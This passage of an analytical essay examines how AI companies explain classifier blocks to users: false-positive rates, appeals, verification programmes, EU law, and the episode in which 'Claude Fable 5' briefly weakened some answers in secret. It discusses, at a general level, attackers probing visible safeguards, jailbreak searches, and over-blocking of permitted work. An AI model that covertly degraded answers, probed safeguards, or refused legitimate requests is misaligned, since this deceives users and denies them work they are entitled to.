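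A few participants were more cynical about the system's expressions of doubt. One thought the system expressed doubt "to absolve it of responsibility" for mistakes. A blocked user could read "our systems can make mistakes" the same way.

### What carries over to a blocked user

We can only infer how well these findings apply to a blocked user. A reader can ignore a forecast or an AI's medical advice, but the engineer can't ignore a block, which hinders her work.

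A blocked user knows her own purpose, so she can judge the block much as someone can judge a forecast after seeing the outcome. If she is sure that the rules allow her request, she recognizes the system's mistake as soon as she reads the notice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports that whether people accept an AI's answers depends more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. This probably applies to her too, and accuracy may matter even more in her case. The block itself would therefore probably reduce her trust in the company more than a sentence admitting doubt would. Such a sentence would at least agree with what she already knows, whereas "suspected misuse" would contradict it.

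The results on forecasters also suggest that an innocent user would find the company more credible if it called a violation "unlikely" than if it gave a 20% chance. But the financial advisor only made a forecast, so the word's advantage might be smaller for a user who has been blocked.

Single-word hedges probably have little effect in refusal and block messages too. If readers overlook "estimated", many will overlook the "may" in "may violate our policy", especially when they are annoyed and want to get back to work.

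It is less clear whether giving numbers would lower trust less than a vague admission when the message explains a block. The ranges in the experiments qualified a statistic that readers could still use. If the engineer read "Of every 100 requests flagged like yours, 16 break our rules", she would learn that the other 84 were blocked by mistake. This could greatly lower her trust, but the loss would be warranted. A company with such a classifier cannot be honest about its error rate and expect people to trust its individual blocks.

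The company's reputation may also suffer more than the statisticians' did, because they only published an uncertain number, while the company disadvantages the user by acting on its doubtful judgment. She could reasonably ask why it stopped her if it wasn't sure.

The improvement that Kim and colleagues found does not apply directly to a blocked request. When the AI expressed doubt, their participants could search the web and give a different answer. The engineer cannot overrule the classifier, so an admission of doubt helps her only if she can act on it, such as by rewording her request or appealing.

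Confidence scores failed to improve decisions partly because people and the AI found the same cases difficult. That result may not apply to the engineer, because she and the classifier have different information. She knows that she owns the server, and the company knows how often it overturns blocks like hers. If the company told her that rate, she could use both facts to decide whether an appeal was worth the trouble.

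### General disclaimers and doubt about one case

"Our systems can make mistakes" is true of every block, so a company can print it on all of them without measuring anything. For the same reason, it cannot help a user tell a good block from a bad one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a mistake after reading = odds before × (chance of seeing the sentence after a mistaken block / chance of seeing it after a correct one)

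If the sentence appears on every block, it doesn't change the odds that a particular block is a mistake. The invented traffic described earlier had 4,995 mistaken flags and 950 correct ones, so the odds of a mistake are about 5.3 to 1 whether or not the user reads the sentence. The sentence could still correct the beliefs of someone who thought the system never made mistakes, but it would give people whose blocks were correct the same reason for doubt as everyone else.

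A statement about the particular case can change the odds that a user assigns to a mistake. In that example, 800 of the 1,000 highest-scoring flags were correct, compared with only 150 of the other 4,945. Suppose the company adds "Most blocks like this one turn out to be mistakes" only to notices in the lower-scoring group. The sentence then appears on 96% of mistaken blocks and 16% of correct ones, so a user who sees it can raise the odds of a mistake from 5.3:1 to about 32:1. In the high-scoring group, where the sentence doesn't appear, the odds are 4:1 that the block is correct.

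The results from Bo and colleagues seem to contradict this argument. The researchers gave 400 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and asked them to estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and answered again. One group saw the same reminder to verify the information under every piece of advice, while another saw the words the AI had been unsure about highlighted. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

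| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Same reminder every time | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |

The general reminder improved people's judgment on both good and bad advice, but the specific highlighting did not significantly improve the ratio. A reminder can help with both kinds of advice because it can prompt people to look again at the question, which contains information about which advice is right. Similarly, "our systems can make mistakes" could prompt the engineer to check whether Anthropic's rules cover her request, but any information she gained would come from the rules rather than the sentence.

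The evidence for the reminder is also fairly weak. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the bean estimates. The LSAT result was the only significant improvement among 12 such comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it with longer use.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study of AI disclaimers, reports that some of its 52 participants took a warning that information might be inaccurate as a sign of honesty and became more confident in the information. But the study's ratings are hard to interpret, because participants reported being influenced by a disclaimer even when the text didn't have one. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of its influence was 3.12 for texts without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with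 one.

Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when error rates are particularly high, so that people don't learn to ignore it. A company that did this with its block notices would have to measure which kinds of blocks are most often wrong. A user who saw the disclaimer would then know that her block was of a kind that is often wrong.

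## Whether users should be told: the arguments for and against disclosure

A company may owe a blocked user the truth about its doubts even if this costs it some of her trust. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A person restricted by a judgment that may be wrong has a claim to know that it may be wrong.
2. Knowing this lets her correct the error or work around it.
3. The company can tell her at an acceptable risk.

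A claim in this sense is a reason that the company would have to outweigh, not an absolute right. The argument therefore fails if disclosure would do enough harm, however useful users would find the information.

### Whether a blocked user has a claim to know

A private company can generally decide what to sell and to whom. That freedom is a reasonable defence of a brief refusal notice, but it does little to justify giving no notice. A locksmith who won't copy a key doesn't owe the customer an estimate of how likely she is to be a burglar, but she at least leaves knowing that she has no copy. If he sold her a key that he had deliberately cut wrong, she could complain even if she accepted his right to refuse.

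The premise also looks too broad, because any judgment may be wrong. Doctors and bank clerks make mistakes, and nobody expects them to mention this every time. A classifier's block can differ because the classifier may be wrong more often and users may know less about its error rate. In the invented traffic described earlier, mistaken flags outnumber correct ones by more than five to one, which few users would guess from "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." If only one flag in 10,000 were mistaken, the company could reasonably mention the possibility of error only on a help page. The case for telling users gets stronger as the real error rate rises above what they would assume.

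The "safety margin" of probably benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose is a harder problem. The company could argue that these blocks are not mistakes, so there is no doubt to disclose. But the engineer still has a claim to know about the margin. Telling her "We may have made a mistake" would mislead her, because it suggests that the company would let the request through if it looked again.

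An attacker whom the classifier correctly stops has little claim to an explanation, but the company can't write separate notices for him and the engineer because it doesn't know which is which.

### What a user gains from knowing

The engineer already knows that she means no harm, but she doesn't know whether the classifier misclassified her request or the company's rule covers all exploits, whatever their purpose. In the first case, a clearer description of the task might help, but in the second, rewording won't help and she should look for another tool. If the notice mentions only the possibility of error and not the rule, she won't know which to do.

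Silence is most harmful when the user doesn't know that the system intervened. Suppose a company secretly weakened the engineer's exploit instead of blocking her request. (Anthropic has never said it does this with cybersecurity requests.) The exploit would fail against her server, and she would conclude that her patch worked. If the company had openly refused, she would know that her patch was still untested.

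Companies can also learn about their mistakes from users who know that a safeguard stopped them. They have other ways to find mistakes. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. But reviewers who read the engineer's request can't see that she owns the server, and she can tell them only if she knows there is something to correct.

### The security objection

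The most serious argument against disclosure is that notices help attackers. If a notice appears only when the classifier flags a request, an attacker can try many requests and learn roughly which ones it flags.

Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the system announces its blocks, he knows immediately which attempts worked. If it answers every request but secretly weakens the answers to those it catches, he has on average one good answer among 19 bad ones, and he has to test them to find it. In practice an attacker learns from each attempt, so the attempts are not independent, and this makes the announcements more useful to him.

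Secrecy protects more when a weakened answer is harder to recognise. An attacker can run a broken exploit and see it fail within minutes, but a flaw in software for training a language model might take weeks and a lot of computing power to show up. Honest users face the same difficulty, so secret weakening is most effective against attackers in the areas where it can do honest users the most harm.

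Secrecy could still benefit honest users as a group. If attackers can find the gaps in a visible safeguard, the company has to widen the safeguard to close them, and the wider version catches more permitted requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers have more trouble finding its gaps. It then affects fewer honest users, although those users don't know they are affected.

The record of Fable 5's visible cybersecurity safeguards is mixed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that removes all of a model's safeguards, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Amazon researchers then found a narrower way past the safeguards. After learning of it, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic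 suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon method enabled only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. Anthropic nevertheless trained the new classifier, which flags more benign requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that notices helped the researchers. But the episode supports the claim that a company will widen a visible safeguard after even a minor failure, and that innocent users will have more of their requests flagged as a result.

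#### Repeated attempts and rules that look arbitrary

Telling users that a refusal is uncertain might encourage them to try again. A determined attacker will try again anyway, but someone who is merely curious about a prohibited topic might persist when a firm refusal would have stopped them. Nobody seems to have measured how many people would do this.

Retrying can also hurt honest users. If the engineer kept rewording her exploit request because the system admitted doubt, her account could look increasingly like an attacker's, and a company that monitors accounts, as OpenAI does, might restrict it. A company that admits doubt should therefore tell her whether further attempts count against her. Monitoring also makes repeated attempts riskier for attackers, since each one leaves a record.

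Expressing doubt may also make a sound rule look arbitrary. A company might have good reasons not to write exploits for the general public, but "we are not certain this is allowed" makes it sound as if the company hasn't decided what its rule is. A driver can accept a speed limit while knowing that speed cameras sometimes misread. A company can likewise separate its rule from the system that applies it: "We don't write working exploits for general users. An automated system judged that you asked for one, and it is sometimes wrong."

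This wording works less well when the company blocks requests as a precaution, because they appear to be within the rules but its system may have underestimated the risk. Such a policy may be justified, but people who discover it for themselves are likely to find it more arbitrary than people who were told the reason.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 was a practical test of the case for secrecy. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. It made the same promise for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic left another safeguard off the post's list but described it in the model's 319-page system card.

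This safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. The programmer Simon Willison preserved Anthropic's original text, which the company has since replaced, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). In that text, Anthropic said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by altering the prompt or adjusting the model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

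Although the first figure is small, the second means that a few organisations would have borne almost all of the effect. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers probably send much more than average, but even if they sent ten times as much, the safeguard would have weakened about 3% of their answers.

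#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It wanted to enforce the ban technically to avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

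After the backlash, Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding the restriction, in a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The company wrote that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and so launch quickly "with very few false positives".

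#### The critics' objections

Some critics objected to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, was appalled that Anthropic could weaken his access to the best models without his knowledge. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, though he found them frustrating, and asked why it hadn't done the same for AI research instead of misleading its users. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned in a post reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026) that hidden degradation "could silently damage all sorts of work", including his own.

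The system card gives some support to Ball's worry. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures in the model during testing, but it didn't report whether the launched version also caused them. A researcher who received a badly reasoned answer would probably have blamed the model or her own question.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that it would slow research on diseases such as cancer. *Open platforms beat power plays* likened the policy to Microsoft forbidding its customers to write competing software. These objections apply equally to a visible restriction.

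#### The reversal

On June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It now treats flagged requests as openly as those about cybersecurity and biology. The company said that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see what safeguards it has and why. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

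Zvi Mowshowitz argued against secrecy in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, after setting out the case for it. He accepted that a visible safeguard would have to cover many more requests, but thought that triggering it openly ten times as often would be less disruptive than leaving users wondering whether Anthropic had tampered with their answers. If 3% of requests made people worry about sabotage, he argued, it would hardly matter to them that only 0.03% were actually affected.

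His comparison also favours openness if one ignores suspicion and counts only the people directly affected. Out of a million requests, a hidden safeguard that acts on 0.03% affects 300, and an open one that acts on 0.3% affects 3,000. If the same share of both groups is innocent, the hidden version does less harm to innocent users only if each secret weakening harms them less than ten times as much as an open fallback. With an open fallback, a user gets a somewhat weaker answer and can take the question elsewhere, whereas a secret weakening could lead her to spend a week searching for a fault in her own work.

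Users who blamed the hidden safeguard for a bad answer would usually have been wrong, however. If 5% of Fable 5's answers were bad for ordinary reasons and the safeguard spoiled another 0.03%, it would be responsible for only about one bad answer in 170. Anthropic described the safeguard in the system card without marking the affected answers, so users had reason to suspect it but no way to tell which answers it had spoiled.

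Later evidence weakens the claim that a visible safeguard must be broad. By September 2026, three months after making its AI development safeguard visible, Anthropic listed AI development among the areas with its lowest false positive rates. It didn't publish the rates, so they may still be higher than under the hidden version. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the biology safeguard also became much narrower in August while staying visible, although it still restricted fields such as virology. Visible safeguards may mainly take longer to narrow, as Anthropic suggested. If so, secrecy let the company launch sooner, and it could have avoided both secrecy and many mistaken blocks by launching later.

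### Four separate choices

Much of the dispute about Fable 5 concerned whether to tell users that a safeguard had acted. A company that tells them must still decide whether to name the policy area, whether to admit that the judgment can be wrong, and whether to reveal the score. The arguments for and against disclosure differ for each choice.

| What the company could disclose | What an honest user gains | What an attacker gains |
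|---|---|---|
| The intervention | She doesn't rely on a weakened answer | He knows which attempts failed |
| The policy area | She knows which rule to check | Little, since he knows what he asked for |
| That the judgment can be wrong | She doesn't assume that she broke a rule | Little, though a casual offender may persist |
| The exact score | She can see how close the decision was | He can measure his progress |

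A company can also disclose an intervention only to users who ask, or only after a delay. When OpenAI began sending some emotional ChatGPT conversations to a different model, its head of ChatGPT said that the chatbot would name the active model "when asked" (Willison, 2025). This helps only users who already suspect a switch. The forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* records OpenAI's plan to add notifications for people whose coding requests it rerouted after cybersecurity checks, which suggests that at least some of them were not yet being notified. A delayed notice would slow attempts to probe the safeguards, but a user might have relied on the weaker answer by then.

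Naming a broad policy area carries little risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already do it for cybersecurity. Pointing to the passage that triggered the classifier would help the engineer much more, especially if the passage came from an old file she had forgotten. But it would also help an attacker more, because he would know what to change, so usefulness and security conflict here.

Admitting fallibility is the easiest of the four to defend on security grounds. Anthropic already does so in public, where any serious attacker can read it, so leaving the admission out of a notice mostly keeps it from ordinary users.

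The security objection is much stronger against showing scores. A score that changes with every attempt shows an attacker whether he is getting closer, even if the system blocks every attempt. The engineer would learn little from an uncalibrated score. OpenAI tells developers that it acts when suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds" but doesn't publish their values, and keeping them secret seems reasonable.

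A measured frequency can give the engineer some of the same information more safely. If the company tells everyone that 16 of every 100 flagged cybersecurity requests break its rules, an attacker sees the same figure however he words his request. The risk grows as the figure becomes more specific. Separate notices for high-scoring and low-scoring flags would give the engineer more information than an average, but they would also give an attacker a crude two-value score by showing which group his request was in. A company might accept this risk where misuse would do limited harm, but use a single figure for the whole policy area if one successful attempt could be catastrophic.

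## What a stopped user can do: reasons, appeals and corrections

Recourse is what a stopped user can do next, such as rewording her request, verifying her identity or appealing. Without it, an admission of doubt does little for her. If the engineer learns that most blocks like hers are mistakes but can't challenge this one, her patch stays untested. At best, she learns sooner that she needs another company's tool. An appeal form also does little for a user who believes a notice saying she broke a rule.

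### What each route costs

| Route | What it costs her | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Minutes, and perhaps a more suspicious-looking account | The classifier misread the request |
| Another model | A weaker answer, and sometimes a second charge | The weaker model has looser safeguards |
| Feedback | Minutes | The company later narrows its safeguards |
| Identity verification | Personal data, paperwork and often days | The rule depends on who is asking |
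| Human review | A wait, and an explanation of her work | A reviewer can check the facts |

Rewording is the easiest option, but the blocked text can trigger the classifier again for as long as it remains in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* therefore recommends editing the earlier message before retrying. Rewording works if the classifier misunderstood the request. But the engineer does want an exploit, which Anthropic's general models are meant to withhold from everyone, so an honest rewording would probably fail too. In *Cyber blocks*, a user on the forum of the coding tool Cursor quoted a block notice that ended, "Try a less sensitive prompt," which for the engineer amounts to advice to ask for something else.

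A user's feedback about a block mostly helps other people. Anthropic uses reports of mistaken blocks to narrow its safeguards but doesn't offer to reconsider the block that prompted the report.

Human review is easier to get for a banned account than for a blocked request. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned users, and OpenAI puts an appeal link in its emails announcing temporary suspensions. OpenAI also lets users appeal other enforcement actions. The examples in its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) include warnings and limits on sharing, but not the blocking of a single request. Anthropic (2026) did offer one customer a review of "the specific block" by email, but that customer had already gone through the company's verification programme for security work.

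### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT offers more complete recourse to adults it mistakes for teenagers. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is used and the general topics discussed. OpenAI said in advance, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), that it would "default to the under-18 experience" when it was not confident or had incomplete information. It therefore chose to restrict some adults in order to protect more teenagers, and it explained this choice to users.

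OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes what happens when a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version. She keeps her account, but ChatGPT may reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. She gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT inviting her to verify her age, and her settings show which age category she is in. To verify, she gives a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Users in Italy may have to give both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. After she verifies, OpenAI stops predicting her age.

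The route has become less certain since the launch. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published in January, promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. OpenAI now tells users that verification is not available for every account, and that a fault in its mobile apps shows the option to some people who cannot use it. Adults moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, but others have to check whether they are eligible.

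According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, many adults were bothered less by the extra step than by having to hand over personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age.

The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's age-prediction system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million people if ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version would instead need to know the share of adults misclassified as minors to judge how common her problem is. OpenAI could reduce the 12% by treating more of the accounts it is unsure about as underage, but that would restrict more adults.

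Verification suits this problem because a document can usually establish a person's age. A passport can show that the engineer is who she claims to be, but not that she owns the server or will use the exploit only to test it. Companies that verify people for security work therefore ask for more than a selfie.

### Verification for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot based on identity and trust. Researchers who needed more permissive models for defensive work could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Verified users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

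Anthropic's equivalent had three levels of access by October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organisation applies once, describes its security work and confirms that it has certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide, or ask for more information, within seven business days. Individuals need a paid plan and can apply only for the level called Defense Access. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Members with Defense Access also have until December 15, 2026 to adopt stronger login protection and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model.

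Getting approval is a lot of trouble for one exploit when the engineer wants to know today whether her patch works. It makes more sense if she tests patches every week, because one approval covers later requests too. The programme covers her company's servers, but a consultant who tests a customer's server needs separate approval for that service.

Approval also depends on things an honest applicant can't change. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Applying can also be difficult. In *Cyber blocks*, a user reported that Anthropic had told him to apply through Cursor, where he could find no way to do so. A reply in the thread said that Cursor was still working on the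 option and would offer it to enterprise customers first. Anthropic's programme now accepts applications through other companies' tools, but only if those companies support it.

Verification can justify fewer blocks even though it doesn't reveal intent. Suppose the odds that a request is prohibited are a tenth as high for verified professionals as for other users. If a request from an unverified user has a 9% chance of being prohibited, its odds are 9 to 91. The same request from a verified professional has odds of 0.9 to 91, or a probability of just under 1%. A company that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should block requests with more than a 1% chance of being prohibited, so it should block this one from the unverified user and allow it from the verified professional.

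Verification can also change which rule applies to a user. Anthropic restricts exploit building for the general public, but approval would move the engineer into a group that may do some of this work. Some limits apply to everyone, however, and Anthropic warns members by email that it will still block ransomware development.

A notice that points to verification is therefore useful to some blocked users and confusing to others. In April, Helton (2026) described in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to identify interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. He received a notice that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", with a link to the verification form. Verification was a sensible next step if he needed access to restricted security work.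 If the classifier had misread a harmless question, he needed someone to correct the mistake, and the notice didn't help him tell which had happened.

### Who pays for a mistaken block

Anthropic's confidence in its classifiers also affects whether users pay for a blocked request. Under the September 2026 billing rule mentioned earlier, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in three areas where it measures few false positives: biology, AI development and the extraction of reasoning. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards by making attackers pay for the thousands of test requests they may send.

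The engineer would pay nothing for an early block, but a biologist would pay the normal price for everything the model had to read, even a long collection of research papers, and get no answer. If the request then fell back to another model, she would pay for that answer as well. Anthropic gives a credit for fallbacks, but it covers only the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model.

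If a classifier interrupts an answer, Anthropic charges for the request and the text already written, regardless of the classifier's confidence or the category. The engineer could therefore pay for an answer that was mistakenly blocked partway through on cybersecurity grounds.

The rule makes most sense if nearly everyone it charges has broken a rule, but a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee this. In the invented traffic described earlier, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of permitted requests. If a better classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of them and caught the same 950 prohibited requests, it would still wrongly flag about 500, so roughly a third of the people charged would be innocent. Biologists whose requests fall in the safety margin would also be charged.

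Charging only for blocks the company is more confident about is still fairer than charging for every early block. Refunds for mistaken blocks would make the policy fairer, but Anthropic's billing rules don't mention them.

### What European law requires

European law gives some users the right to receive reasons for a decision and to appeal it, but it is unclear how much of this applies to a blocked chatbot request. The main law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2022. Four of its duties directly concern uncertainty about a decision and users' options for challenging it.

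| Duty | Article | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the affected user specific reasons for a restriction, including any use of automated means | 17 | Hosting services, which store information for users |
| Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | 15(1)(e) | Online intermediaries, with exceptions for small companies |
| Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them solely by automated means | 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, with exceptions for small companies |
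| Break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language | 42(2)(c) | Very large online platforms |

Article 17 also requires the company to tell the user which rule it relied on and how she can challenge the decision, but not how likely the decision is to be wrong. A company could comply by writing that an automated system made the decision, without adding that the system makes mistakes. The duty to publish error rates applies to the system as a whole, so meeting it would not tell the engineer how doubtful her own block was.

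#### Does the DSA cover a blocked request?

Article 17 applies to restrictions on information that the user provided. Removing a user's post clearly restricts such information. Blocking the engineer's request is a less clear case, because the chatbot withholds an answer that has not been written yet. A lawyer could argue that Article 17 still applies, since the chatbot stores the engineer's conversation and the company has suspended part of its service because of what she wrote. The company could reply that it has only declined to produce an answer.

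Anthropic and OpenAI describe the scope of the EU Digital Services Act (DSA) differently. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. It lists the classifiers that screen requests among the protections for parts of the service outside the DSA. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface as a covered service and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but it doesn't specify whether these include blocked requests. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's report on the previous year covered terminated accounts and the moderation of particular features.

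On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that this was a first for an AI chatbot. The designation brings stricter duties from January 2027, including risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers. None of these added duties is a duty to explain an individual block, and Article 42's language breakdown applies to very large platforms rather than search engines.

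The designation also leaves open the status of ordinary chat. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that many conversations never search the web. They suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. Even if the Commission agreed, users would benefit from better oversight of the service as a whole but gain no new right to appeal a refusal.

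Article 12 imposes a more modest duty that may help sooner. As reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, it requires online intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as the single point of contact for EU users, along with a phone number. If the engineer lives in the EU, she can use Article 12 to ask for a person, but the article doesn't oblige that person to reverse the block.

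#### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Companies that rely on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The regulation also gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

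Blocking one exploit request probably doesn't have a significant effect on the engineer, especially if a weaker model answers instead. Losing an account that she needs for her job comes closer to one. Age prediction is more clearly profiling, because OpenAI infers a personal characteristic from behaviour, but it is doubtful that losing access to some content counts as a significant effect. OpenAI still gives users an address where they can object to this use of their data. For chatbots, the boundary between an inconvenience and a significant effect remains unsettled.

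#### What companies publish about their errors

The duty to publish error indicators has produced little that a blocked chatbot user could use. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" but gives no error rate. OpenAI reported that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, but without a baseline figure, readers can't work out how often the model is wrong.

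Social media companies do publish figures on the precision of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms reported precision from 86% (YouTube, excluding advertisements) to 99.8% (X). If these figures are right, between one in seven and one in 500 flagged items were acceptable, depending on the platform.

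The figures come from the companies themselves, and other parts of their reporting are unreliable. X marked nearly all its decisions in the EU's public database as made without automation, even though it often acted almost instantly. Three platforms reported accuracy by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. KPMG compared audits under the DSA and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially those on handling internal complaints.

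### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Companies more often publish how many decisions they reverse on appeal. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) give figures for banned accounts but not for blocked requests. The last two columns below are derived from those figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
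|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage shows what share of bans were mistaken. Users filed about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026, and those who appealed may differ from those who didn't. The error rate would be 0.37% only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. It would be 10.6% only if reviewers judged every appeal correctly and mistakes were equally common among users who didn't appeal. Some appeals may also be about bans from before that period.

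The same reasoning applies to blocked requests. Let e be the share of blocks that are mistaken, a_m the share of wrongly blocked users who appeal, and a_c the share of correctly blocked users who appeal. If reviewers are always right,

reversal rate = (e × a_m) / (e × a_m + (1 − e) × a_c)

The share of mistaken blocks among those appealed equals the share among all blocks only if wrongly and rightly blocked users are equally likely to appeal, or if all blocks are right or all are wrong. Suppose a company makes 100,000 blocks, of which 4,000 are mistaken, and 1,000 wrongly blocked users and 1,500 rightly blocked users appeal. If the company decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 40% of appealed blocks, although only 4% of all its blocks were wrong.

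Maynard calculated from large platforms' reports that they overturned about 40% of the decisions that users appealed in the second half of 2025. A handful of companies accounted for most of the complaints, and they did not all count complaints in the same way. A reversal rate of about 40% is compatible with the high precision that platforms report, because people with a good case may be much more likely to appeal.

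The reversal rate can also be low when many blocks are mistakes. In the invented traffic, 84% of flags were wrong. Suppose 300 of the wrongly blocked users appealed, and reviewers reversed only 30 of the blocks because they couldn't confirm that the other 270 users were honest. The engineer could easily be among those 270. The company would report a reversal rate of 10%, although all 300 blocks were mistakes.

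Appealing carries a risk. OpenAI warns that misusing the complaints process, for example by sending clearly unfounded notices, may lead to action against the user. According to Maynard, large platforms suspend far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports. Someone who is unsure whether she broke a rule may therefore not appeal, and if her block was a mistake, it will never appear among the reversed decisions.
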